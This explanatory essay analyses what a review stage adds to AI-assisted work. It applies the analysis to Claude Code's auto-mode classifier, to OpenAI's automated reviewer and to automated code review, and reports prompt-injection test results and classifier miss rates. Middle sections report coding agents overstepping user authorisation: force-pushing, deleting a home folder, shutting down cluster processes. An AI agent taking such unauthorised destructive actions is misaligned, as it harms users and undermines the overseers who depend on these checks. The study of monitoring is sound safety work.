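# What a separate review stage adds to an AI-assisted process, and what is lost when it is removed

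## How to calculate what a review stage is worth

A review stage is a check, made by a person or a computer model, that can stop, correct or flag a piece of work before it takes effect. Most processes in which mistakes have serious consequences include more than one check, so that one may catch a mistake another missed. For example, two radiologists read the same mammogram, a second nurse recalculates a drug dose, and a programmer reads a colleague's change to a program after automatic tests have run on it. Engineers call this redundancy or defence in depth.

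Artificial intelligence has put pressure on these arrangements in two ways. Language models and image classifiers can do some of the checking much more cheaply than people can, so organisations are tempted to add automatic stages and drop human ones. The same models produce code, summaries and candidate matches faster than people can read them, so the human stage becomes the bottleneck. Either way, somebody has to decide how much one check adds to the others, and few people calculate it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

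### The parts of a reviewed process

The calculation starts with a process that handles a stream of items, such as medical images, code changes or commands proposed by a software agent. Some of the items contain an error and the rest are sound. An error that passes every stage and takes effect is an *escaped error*, and it causes some harm. A stage can also stop or flag sound work, which is a *false alarm*.

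The value of a review stage depends on its *unique catches*, the errors that it detects and every other stage misses. People usually quote its *catch rate* instead, which is the share of all errors reaching the stage that it detects, measured on its own. Catch rate is a poor guide to what would happen without the stage. Suppose a reviewer detects 90 of every 100 errors, but the automatic tests would have stopped all 90 anyway. Removing that reviewer lets no more errors through. Removing a reviewer who detects only 5 of every 100, all of which the tests miss, lets five more through.

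In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found both patterns in checks on AI agents. Yang tested a set of fixed pattern-matching rules and four language models acting as judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which needed blocking. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when it was used alone. But when the rules were combined with three judges, exactly the same bad actions got through with or without the extra rules. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of the bad actions, but it still stopped two or three that any given trio of judges missed. This is a single-author preprint that used composed test cases and no attacker adapting to the checks, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

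### The formula and a worked example

The *marginal value* of a stage is the loss that its unique catches prevent, minus what the stage costs to run. The loss side is a product of four numbers:

> added loss from removal = number of items × error rate × probability that this stage catches an error and all others miss it × cost of an escaped error

The reviewers' labour, the delay to queued work, and the false alarms all reduce what the review stage is worth. False alarms count because somebody has to look at each one and release it.

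Suppose 10,000 items arrive and 200 contain errors. Stage A catches 160 of the 200 and stage B catches 120, so their catch rates are 80% and 60%. Each escaped error costs $500. Running B costs $0.80 per item, including delay and false alarms, or $8,000 in total.

A misses 40 errors, and B's value depends on how many of those it would catch, which these figures alone don't determine. Two stages are *independent* if a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. If A and B were independent, B would catch its usual 60% of A's misses, or 24 errors. But suppose somebody compares the two stages' verdicts and finds more *overlap* than independence would produce, meaning that the stages tend to catch and miss the same errors.

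| Outcome for the 200 errors | If misses were independent | As measured |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages catch the error | 96 | 114 |
| Only A catches it | 64 | 46 |
| Only B catches it | 24 | 6 |
| Neither catches it | 16 | 34 |

Both columns are consistent with catch rates of 80% and 60%. In the independent case, B's unique catches are 12% of all errors, so removing B adds 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.12 × 500 = 12,000 dollars in losses, which is more than the 8,000 dollars B costs to run. In the measured case, B's unique catches are only 3% of all errors, so removing it adds 3,000 dollars in losses, and B costs 5,000 dollars more than it saves.

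The cost of an escaped error needs to be estimated as carefully as the number of errors. The average cost over all errors is the wrong one to use, because the errors that only B catches may be unlike the rest. If one of the six would have cost 50,000 dollars, the six together would have cost 52,500, and dropping B to save 8,000 would lose money. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, drew the same distinction for debugging, where a technique can be efficient at finding faults but do little for reliability if those faults rarely make a program fail. They therefore derived one set of results for faults found and another for failures prevented, in which each fault is weighted by how often it causes a failure.

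If every error costs 500 dollars, B loses money. It breaks even if its unique catches save an average of about 1,333 dollars each. An organisation can estimate the four counts from a sample of its work, but six unique catches are weak evidence of how often a very expensive error occurs. Where rare, very expensive errors make up most of the cost, the decision depends largely on a judgement about them.

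### Marginal values do not add up

Removing B alone loses 6 catches, and removing A alone loses 46. Removing both loses 166, more than the sum of 52, because it also lets through the 114 errors that both stages catch. Neither stage's marginal value includes those errors, because if one stage is removed, the other still catches them.

This can badly mislead an organisation when separate departments manage separate checks. If A costs 2.50 dollars per item, or 25,000 dollars in all, its manager can show that the stage loses money, because its 46 unique catches are worth only 23,000 dollars. B's manager can show the same, with unique catches worth 3,000 dollars against a cost of 8,000 dollars. Both calculations are correct, but each assumes that the other stage stays in place. If both managers act on them, the organisation saves 33,000 dollars in running costs and loses 83,000 dollars to escaped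 errors.

A stage's marginal value therefore depends on which other stages are in place. Once B is removed, A's unique catches rise from 46 to 160, which justifies its $25,000 cost. The sensible procedure is to remove at most one stage, then recount the unique catches.

Replacing a stage requires a separate calculation from removing it, because the new check also catches errors. Suppose stage C catches only 80 of the 200 errors (40%), compared with B's 120 (60%), but finds 20 of the 40 that A misses, compared with B's 6. Choosing by catch rate would mean keeping B, even though C would catch more of the errors that A misses.

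### Why separate checkers miss the same errors

In the measured case, B misses 34 of the 40 errors that A misses, though the two sets of staff may never have met. The classic explanation comes from software engineering. Designers of safety-critical systems proposed having separate teams write programs to the same specification and letting the programs vote. They hoped the programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why that hope was unreasonable even if the teams never communicated.

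Their argument carries over to review with a change of nouns. Give each error a difficulty θ, the probability that a checker drawn at random from some pool misses it. Draw two checkers separately and keep them apart. On any given error the chance that both miss is θ × θ, so for that error their misses are independent. But errors arrive in a mixture, and the figure for the whole process is the average of θ² over the mixture. The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by exactly the variance:

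> probability that both miss = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Variance is never negative, and here it is zero only if every error is equally hard to spot. In any real process some errors are harder to spot than others, so the share of errors that two checkers from the same pool both miss will be higher than the product of their individual miss rates.

Suppose half of the errors are easy and each checker misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each checker misses 50%. The mean miss rate is 30%, and multiplying 30% by itself gives a 9% chance that two checkers both miss an error. The true chance is 13%, the average of 1% for easy errors and 25% for hard ones. The extra four percentage points are the variance of the miss rate, since each group's rate lies 0.2 from the mean and 0.2² is 0.04. Five in six of the errors the first checker misses are hard, so the second checker misses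 43% of them rather than 30%.

The discrepancy can be far larger when failures are rare and concentrated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented case in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands. Multiplying that rate by itself gives an estimate that two programs fail together on about 0.003% of demands, but the correct figure is 0.37%, roughly 110 times as high.

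The same review describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems that took the majority verdict of three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some trios did worse than some single programs. The theory also doesn't predict how a particular pair will perform. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ for a new project would require many separately written programs. In practice, the result is a reason to measure the combined catch rate rather than calculate it by multiplying the separate rates.

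The 1985 model draws every checker from one pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs written by different methods. For review stages of different kinds, each error then has two difficulties, one for A and one for B, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

> probability that both miss = mean of θ<sub>A</sub> × mean of θ<sub>B</sub> + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>

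The covariance is positive when the same errors are hard for both stages to catch, and negative when errors that are hard for one are easy for the other. In the worked example, the product of the two miss rates is 0.20 × 0.40, or 8%, but both stages miss 17% of the errors. If nothing else links the stages, the covariance accounts for the other nine percentage points. If the covariance were minus four points and B's catch rate were still 60%, B would catch 32 of A's 40 misses, and these unique catches would be worth 16,000 dollars.

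Negative covariance has been found in experimental data. Littlewood and colleagues used results from an experiment in which computer science students looked for planted faults in two simulated railway signalling programs, with eight faults in each. Some students read the code and others ran tests. On one program, the readers missed 44.0% of the faults and the testers 49.3%, so a reader and a tester would together miss 21.7% if their misses were independent. The calculated figure was 17.9%, because the two methods tended to miss different faults. One fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers. Two readers would have missed 25.3%, so adding a tester to a reader would have caught more faults than adding a second reader, even though readers did better than testers on their own. On the other program, the covariance was slightly positive, and the pair missed 19.9%, against 19.4%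 under independence. The joint figures were calculated by combining the two groups' miss rates for each fault, not by observing actual pairs, and sixteen faults is a small sample.

Besides hard errors, shared circumstances can also make two checks fail together. Two reviewers may rely on the same wrong specification, or two programs on the same faulty sensor. Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. If a common cause defeats both checks with probability q<sub>cc</sub>, and they otherwise fail independently with probabilities q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub>, the chance that both fail is q<sub>cc</sub> + (1 − q<sub>cc</sub>) × q<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>2</sub>. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) notes that even a comparatively small common cause can account for most of that chance when the individual checks are good. For example, if two independent checks each fail once in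 a hundred times, both fail once in ten thousand times. Adding a common cause that defeats both once in a thousand times makes the combined failure about eleven times as likely.

Checks by related AI models raise the same concern. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model that writes code and a model from the same family that reviews it share their architecture, training text and reward signal, so their joint miss rate should approach that of either one alone. Yang's measurements partly support this hypothesis. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the bad actions, and both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The pattern-matching rules missed 13.4% and one of the judges missed 10.5%, but both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independence. It remained unclear how much of the judges' overlap came from hard cases and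 how much from the models' similarity, as Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from about 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

### Rules for combining verdicts

The calculations for A and B so far assume that either stage can stop an item. Other rules are common, and the same two stages perform quite differently under them. Suppose A flags 200 of the 9,800 sound items and B flags 100, including 20 that A also flagged.

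| Rule | Errors stopped | Escaped errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either stage can stop an item | 166 | 34 | 280 |
| Both must agree before an item stops | 114 | 86 | 20 |
| B sees everything and can overrule A | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| A works alone | 160 | 40 | 200 |

If either stage can stop the work, an error escapes only when both miss it, but a false alarm from either one holds up a sound item. If both must agree to stop the work, an error escapes when either misses it, but a sound item is held up only when both raise a false alarm. This second rule is easy to confuse with requiring both stages to approve an item before release, which is the same as letting either stage stop it. If an escaped error costs 500 dollars and running costs are ignored, the two rules cost the same when a false alarm costs 100 dollars, and letting either stage stop the work is cheaper when a false alarm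 costs less. At 100 dollars, however, using stage A alone costs 40,000 dollars, compared with 45,000 under either rule.

Under some rules, a stage can even increase the number of errors that escape. When both stages must agree before work is held back, removing B cuts escaped errors from 86 to 40 but raises false alarms from 20 to 200. Under that rule, B helps only by releasing sound work that A flagged, and it releases 46 errors along with it.

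If B makes the final decision on every item and doesn't use A's flags, A has no effect on the outcome, and its marginal value is zero minus its cost. A is worth having only if its flags help B find errors that B would otherwise miss. Many supervisors have less power than B. A supervisor who can release items that A stopped, but never looks at items that A passed, recreates the agreement rule and so catches nothing that A missed.

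With three or more stages, a majority vote can decide. Voting works well for errors that most checkers catch, but adding voters makes the result worse for errors that most checkers miss. If each checker has a 60% chance of missing a particular error, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time and a majority of five misses it 68% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that using more language models as judges can make them more likely to accept a wrong answer when they share blind spots.

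Automatic checks can often pass a doubtful case to a person. This should count as a catch only if a person is there and catches the problem. In Yang's data, one judge deferred on 47 of the 560 bad actions. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether deferrals were scored as catches or misses, and each time counting them as catches favoured that judge. If an organisation removes its human reviewers but keeps such a check, the check becomes less valuable too, because nobody is there to catch the bad actions it defers.

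### When people know that another check follows

The formula treats catch rates as fixed, but people may look less carefully when they know that somebody else has looked or will look, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Cymek (2024) tested this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, using simulated mammogram readings to compare people working alone with pairs who inspected the same images one after the other. Neither inspector reduced their effort when the later one could not see the earlier one's marks, but later inspectors spent significantly less time searching when the marks were visible. In both experiments, the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

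A reliable machine that checks work before a person does may have a similar effect. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), an experiment with 42 participants, people searched circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot that had marked nearly all the defects correctly but missed five. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3, although those working after the robot searched almost the whole board and rated their effort as high.

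The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding security guards can reduce security through common-mode errors, shirking and overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take bigger risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple guard force and found support for two of the three mechanisms. *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, a reply to Sagan, agrees that the size of a guard force needs careful thought but objects that his argument does not rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards.

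Counts taken while both stages are running may therefore not describe how either stage performs alone. Suppose A's reviewers catch 164 errors instead of 160 once they know that B is gone. Escaped errors then rise by two, from 34 to 36, rather than by the six we would predict from the table.

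## Replacing a person's approval of a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run commands and send requests over the internet while it works on a programming task. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to show the user each command or file edit by default and wait for the user to approve or reject it, which made the user a review stage.

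Anthropic has since given most of that job to a second model, called the classifier, which checks proposed actions and lets them run or blocks them. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this "auto mode" on March 24 as an optional preview. On August 14 the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in late October it began extending the default to most Claude apps.

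Because a classifier replaces the person's approval, fewer errors may go uncaught than before. Anthropic has published many of the figures needed to work out what the person would add if the approval prompts were kept alongside the classifier.

### What the classifier reviews

Much of what the agent does never reaches the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's rules for allowing, refusing or asking about particular commands. It then approves actions that only read data and most edits to files in the project folder, which a programmer can inspect and undo later. The classifier checks most of what remains, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

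Users often write rules to avoid approval prompts, and some of these rules are broad enough to let any program run. Auto mode suspends the broad rules and keeps the narrow ones. A narrow rule can still allow a command with a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't foresee. To cover most of these cases, Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, though this adds some delay.

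The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's past and proposed actions. It doesn't normally receive the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives two reasons for withholding this text. The agent could otherwise argue the classifier into a bad decision, and hostile text on a web page could mislead both models at once.

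Limiting what Anthropic's classifier sees also removes some useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. But when Anthropic gave the classifier the missing material, it did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had asked for. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages too, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. By contrast, OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the automated reviewer in Codex, its coding agent, receives the results of earlier actions and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning.

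When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return until the user approves the prompted action. Users can also look through recently blocked actions and let the agent retry one.

The user doesn't normally see which commands the classifier allowed, so they can't catch the ones it should have blocked. The exception is any command covered by a rule that always requires the user's approval, such as a rule for commands that upload code to a shared repository. Claude Code applies these rules before it runs the classifier.

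### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that users had largely stopped reading the approval prompts. Its March post reported that users approved 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks, which suggests that they do read some of what they are asked to approve.

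A high approval rate is, by itself, weak evidence that a reviewer is inattentive. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it handled in a sample of the company's own work, a rate that boredom cannot explain. Users may also reject a plan because they dislike the design, without having spotted any danger.

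Many users had removed the human stage for themselves before Anthropic replaced it. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

Recent work on developers supports the fatigue explanation, though most of it doesn't measure how many errors get through. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver, and shouldn't be read as growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts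 in a session. In 31, the user saw a prompt that didn't reveal what the command would do. For example, the prompt `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Paying more attention to these prompts wouldn't have helped much, because they left out information the user needed.

Users can approve commands automatically and still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped checking every command and instead looked occasionally at the whole job, a change that a count of approved prompts would not show.

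### The test with 1,053 testers

To measure how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic showed commands already known to be dangerous to 1,053 professional testers. It recruited them through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

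Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. So both blocked 937 − 800 = 137 commands, and neither blocked 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
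| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

On these commands, replacing the person with the classifier cuts the escaped errors from 910 to 116. Keeping both, with either the person or the classifier able to stop a command, would cut the errors only to 110, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The person adds even less than their low catch rate suggests. Testers caught 13.6% of the commands overall, but only 6 (5.2%) of the 116 that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance if the trials were independent, but Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few commands, the classifier's 116 misses could come from a handful that people also happened to find hard.

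Whether six catches are worth having depends on how often dangerous commands turn up and how long it takes to read the harmless ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and that a person spends five seconds on each prompt. At the study's rates, a person working beside the classifier would make one unique catch in every 175,500 prompts, or about 244 hours of reading. The prompts would be worthwhile only if the average command caught this way would have done more damage than 244 hours of a programmer's time is worth. That seems unlikely for routine work on a backed-up project, but it's quite possible for commands that could destroy a company's customer database. The experiment didn't measure how much damage the six commands would have done.

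Interruptions are a burden in any case. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work freely. Without the automated reviewer, the agent would have stopped to ask a person about each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer route in 4 of the refused cases and asked the user in the other 3.

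#### How catches fell during a session

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but not most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. The comparison may also exaggerate the decline, because testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked fastest all along, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Still, if the decline is real, a person who sees only a few prompts will catch more per prompt than one who sees hundreds. This favours keeping human approval for a short list of serious actions rather than requiring it for every action.

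It also matters after the classifier blocks a command. If a person made the final decision on every blocked command and approved them at the testers' rate, only 137 of the 1,053 would stay blocked. Auto mode is unlikely to do that badly, because the agent often changes its approach without asking, and a user who knows that the classifier blocked a command has a reason to look harder. But the 89% figure measures only the classifier's verdicts, so it doesn't account for dangerous commands that users later approve.

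### Commands that are dangerous only in context

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, designed the study. The testers' situation also differed from that of most users. They worked in an environment built for the experiment, so they had no project of their own to lose and were new to the code. A programmer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read a prompt and knows more about what the command would affect. It's hard to say how much difference this makes, because the commands were also plainly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch than most real mistakes.

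The choice of commands matters more than the choice of testers. A plainly dangerous command only tests whether the reviewer is paying attention, and a model is more attentive than a bored person. Many of the agent's real mistakes are harmful only because the user meant something else. Deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) is routine if the user asked for it, but seriously harmful if a colleague was still using it. The user knows what they asked for and what they'd be upset to lose, while the classifier has to infer both from a few messages.

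Anthropic's March post reports a test on mistakes of this kind, using 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

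A person ought to have the most to add on these errors. A person did catch some of the 52 cases, because Anthropic drew them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. If some of the roughly nine misses were among the refusals, catches that only the person made could be a far larger share here than the 0.6% in the tester study, but Anthropic doesn't give the breakdown. The sample also can't provide a human catch rate, because it leaves out any action that the employee approved and nobody flagged later.

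*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), reports a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

In the same March post, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand, and said the classifier is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August announcement is consistent with this because it compares the classifier with a typical user clicking through prompts, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

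Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his own coding but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they don't show how common such habits are. But all three people kept their own check on actions that are hard or awkward to undo.

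### A step that lets more dangerous actions through

The 17% miss rate results partly from the choice to have the classifier work in two steps. The first step makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second step reviews the same material, reasons about it at length and makes the final decision. Because the second step runs only on flagged actions, it can release them but can't catch anything the first step missed.

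| Share of actions | First step alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step has no unique catches under the marginal value formula. It makes the classifier miss more of the actions it should block, but Anthropic added it because the classifier would otherwise block about one harmless action in twelve.

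The second step can still be worthwhile. Suppose again that one action in a thousand is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the second step cancels about 810 false alarms and, at the miss rates from the 52 real cases, lets through about one more dangerous action. It is worth having if a missed dangerous action does less harm than about 780 false alarms. A false alarm in auto mode usually just makes the agent try once more, so the second step looks sensible for ordinary programming. It looks much worse where one missed action could destroy something irreplaceable, and a team in that position might reasonably use the first step alone and accept the interruptions.

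False alarms can also reduce safety, because users who see too many can turn the whole check off, as many did with the original prompts. A stage that blocks 8.5% of harmless work may therefore catch fewer errors in practice than a more lenient one, even if it catches more on a test set. Anthropic hasn't published a test of how many users would turn off the stricter version.

### Harm in real sessions

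Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database.

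This is the announcement's only evidence about consequences in ordinary work, and it points in the same direction as the tester study. But it does not establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

In May and June auto mode was still optional, so users chose which kind of approval to use. If many of them switched back to manual approval for production systems, as the engineer at Gusto does, the manual group would contain more of the sessions in which a mistake could do serious damage. Its rate would then be higher even if the two checks worked equally well. Other differences could raise the auto mode rate instead. For example, auto mode sessions may run longer, which would give the agent more chances to do harm in each one.

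The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the monitoring may not flag both modes equally often. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. At the reported percentages, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would have the higher rate across all sessions. These flagging rates are invented, and the real ones could just as easily widen the gap in auto mode's favour. A randomised trial would settle this by assigning similar users to one mode or the other and counting harm across all their sessions.

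### Prompt injection and the model underneath

Some dangerous actions begin with a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or other material that the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 such scenarios 10 times each. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as sending out private data.

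| Agent and model | Attacks that succeeded without automated review | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% (average) | 0% |

With OpenAI's model, the protected setting prevented about 95 successful attacks in 720 attempts. With the Claude models, there were almost no successful attacks to prevent. If the 0.09% is an average over the three models in the test, with 720 attempts each, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160. The formula counts only errors that reach the check, so the same reviewer might become far more valuable or almost useless if a company replaced one model with another.

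The figures can't be used to compare the two companies' reviewers, because each reviewer worked with a different agent. They also don't isolate the effect of review. Codex's Full Access mode, the unprotected case, removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so both may have contributed to the fall from 19.03% to 5.83%. Auto mode likewise combines its reviewer with a separate scan that warns the agent about suspicious text before the agent reads it. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change them.

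Zero successes in 720 attempts is also less conclusive than it looks. If all the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. But they were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are likely to end alike. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 trials, and the true rate could be as high as about 4%. The attackers had tuned their scenarios against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would tune them against the current model and its classifier.

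The programmer and commentator Simon Willison responded to the announcement by asking for more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026). According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026), a security researcher later reported successful attacks on auto mode in a small number of trials.

Anthropic had earlier worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to look for attacks that the classifier missed. After Anthropic changed the classifier in response, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. An update that improves a review stage overall can still make it miss things it used to catch, so an organisation that relies on it to catch a particular problem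 should test for that problem again after each update.

A classifier that adds almost no protection against prompt injection may still be very useful, because agents also make mistakes without being attacked. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted users' files. Most commonly, the user had turned off both the sandbox and automated review, and the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary one. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped similar mistakes by agents its own staff were using. In one case, the agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

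It's harder to tell how often such catches happen. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Somebody would have to read the blocked commands to learn how many were dangerous.

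## Merging code changes without a human reviewer

Auto mode's classifier controls what a coding agent does while it works. Most software teams use code review to make the separate decision of whether the agent's code becomes part of a product. A programmer or an agent submits changes as a *pull request*, a page that shows colleagues which lines would change and lets them comment, ask for corrections or approve. When the request has the required approvals, somebody merges it into the shared code. If a merged change proves faulty, the team can *revert* it by merging another change that undoes it.

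*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes code review as a way to find faults before the code reaches users and for reviewers to learn how their colleagues' parts of the program work. The marginal value formula covers the first purpose fairly well but has no term for the second, because what a reviewer learns today helps in some later review or repair.

Wang's post, dated October 15, 2026, describes a team that has automated most of the first job. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, and the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Low-risk changes don't need anyone's approval.

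### How a change reaches users

Most of the checking happens before the pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in code. A second agent then reads the changes in a fresh session.

Opening the pull request starts several automatic stages, any of which can block the merge. One stage runs the tests on every platform that Claude Code supports. In another stage, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. Findings with enough votes appear as comments, and each comment blocks the merge until the author fixes the bug or closes the thread with a reason. A separate review checks for security flaws.

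A classifier then decides how many people must approve the change. A summary of the post by the Japanese technology site @IT gives the tiers:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automatic reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
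| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can flag a change for human review even when its tier doesn't require it, and changes to some parts of the code always need it.

Once a change has its approvals, the tests run again on the newest version of the shared code, because two changes that each pass alone can break the program together. New features usually start behind a flag, a switch that turns them on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use the feature first, then users on the "latest" release channel, and then users on the "stable" one. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag or revert the change.

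If the team removes human approval from the low tier, it loses only the catches that no other check would have made. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewing a low-risk change takes 15 dollars of an engineer's time and that one review in 500 produces such a catch. Each catch then costs 7,500 dollars. That's poor value if the team could have switched the feature off within an hour, but good value if the fault would have exposed users' passwords. Fast rollback therefore makes human review less valuable, but only for harm that a rollback can undo.

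The arrangement also depends heavily on the classifier that assigns the tiers. If it puts a dangerous change in the low tier, the change skips human review, the only check that doesn't rely on a model or a test. Claude both writes and reviews most of this code, so it may well miss the same problems in review that it missed when writing.

Anthropic recommends a more cautious process to its customers. It sells a version of the model reviewer that posts findings and leaves approval to people, according to @IT. Anthropic's training course tells customers to require approval from a code owner, the person responsible for the part of the code being changed.

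### Fewer reverts per change

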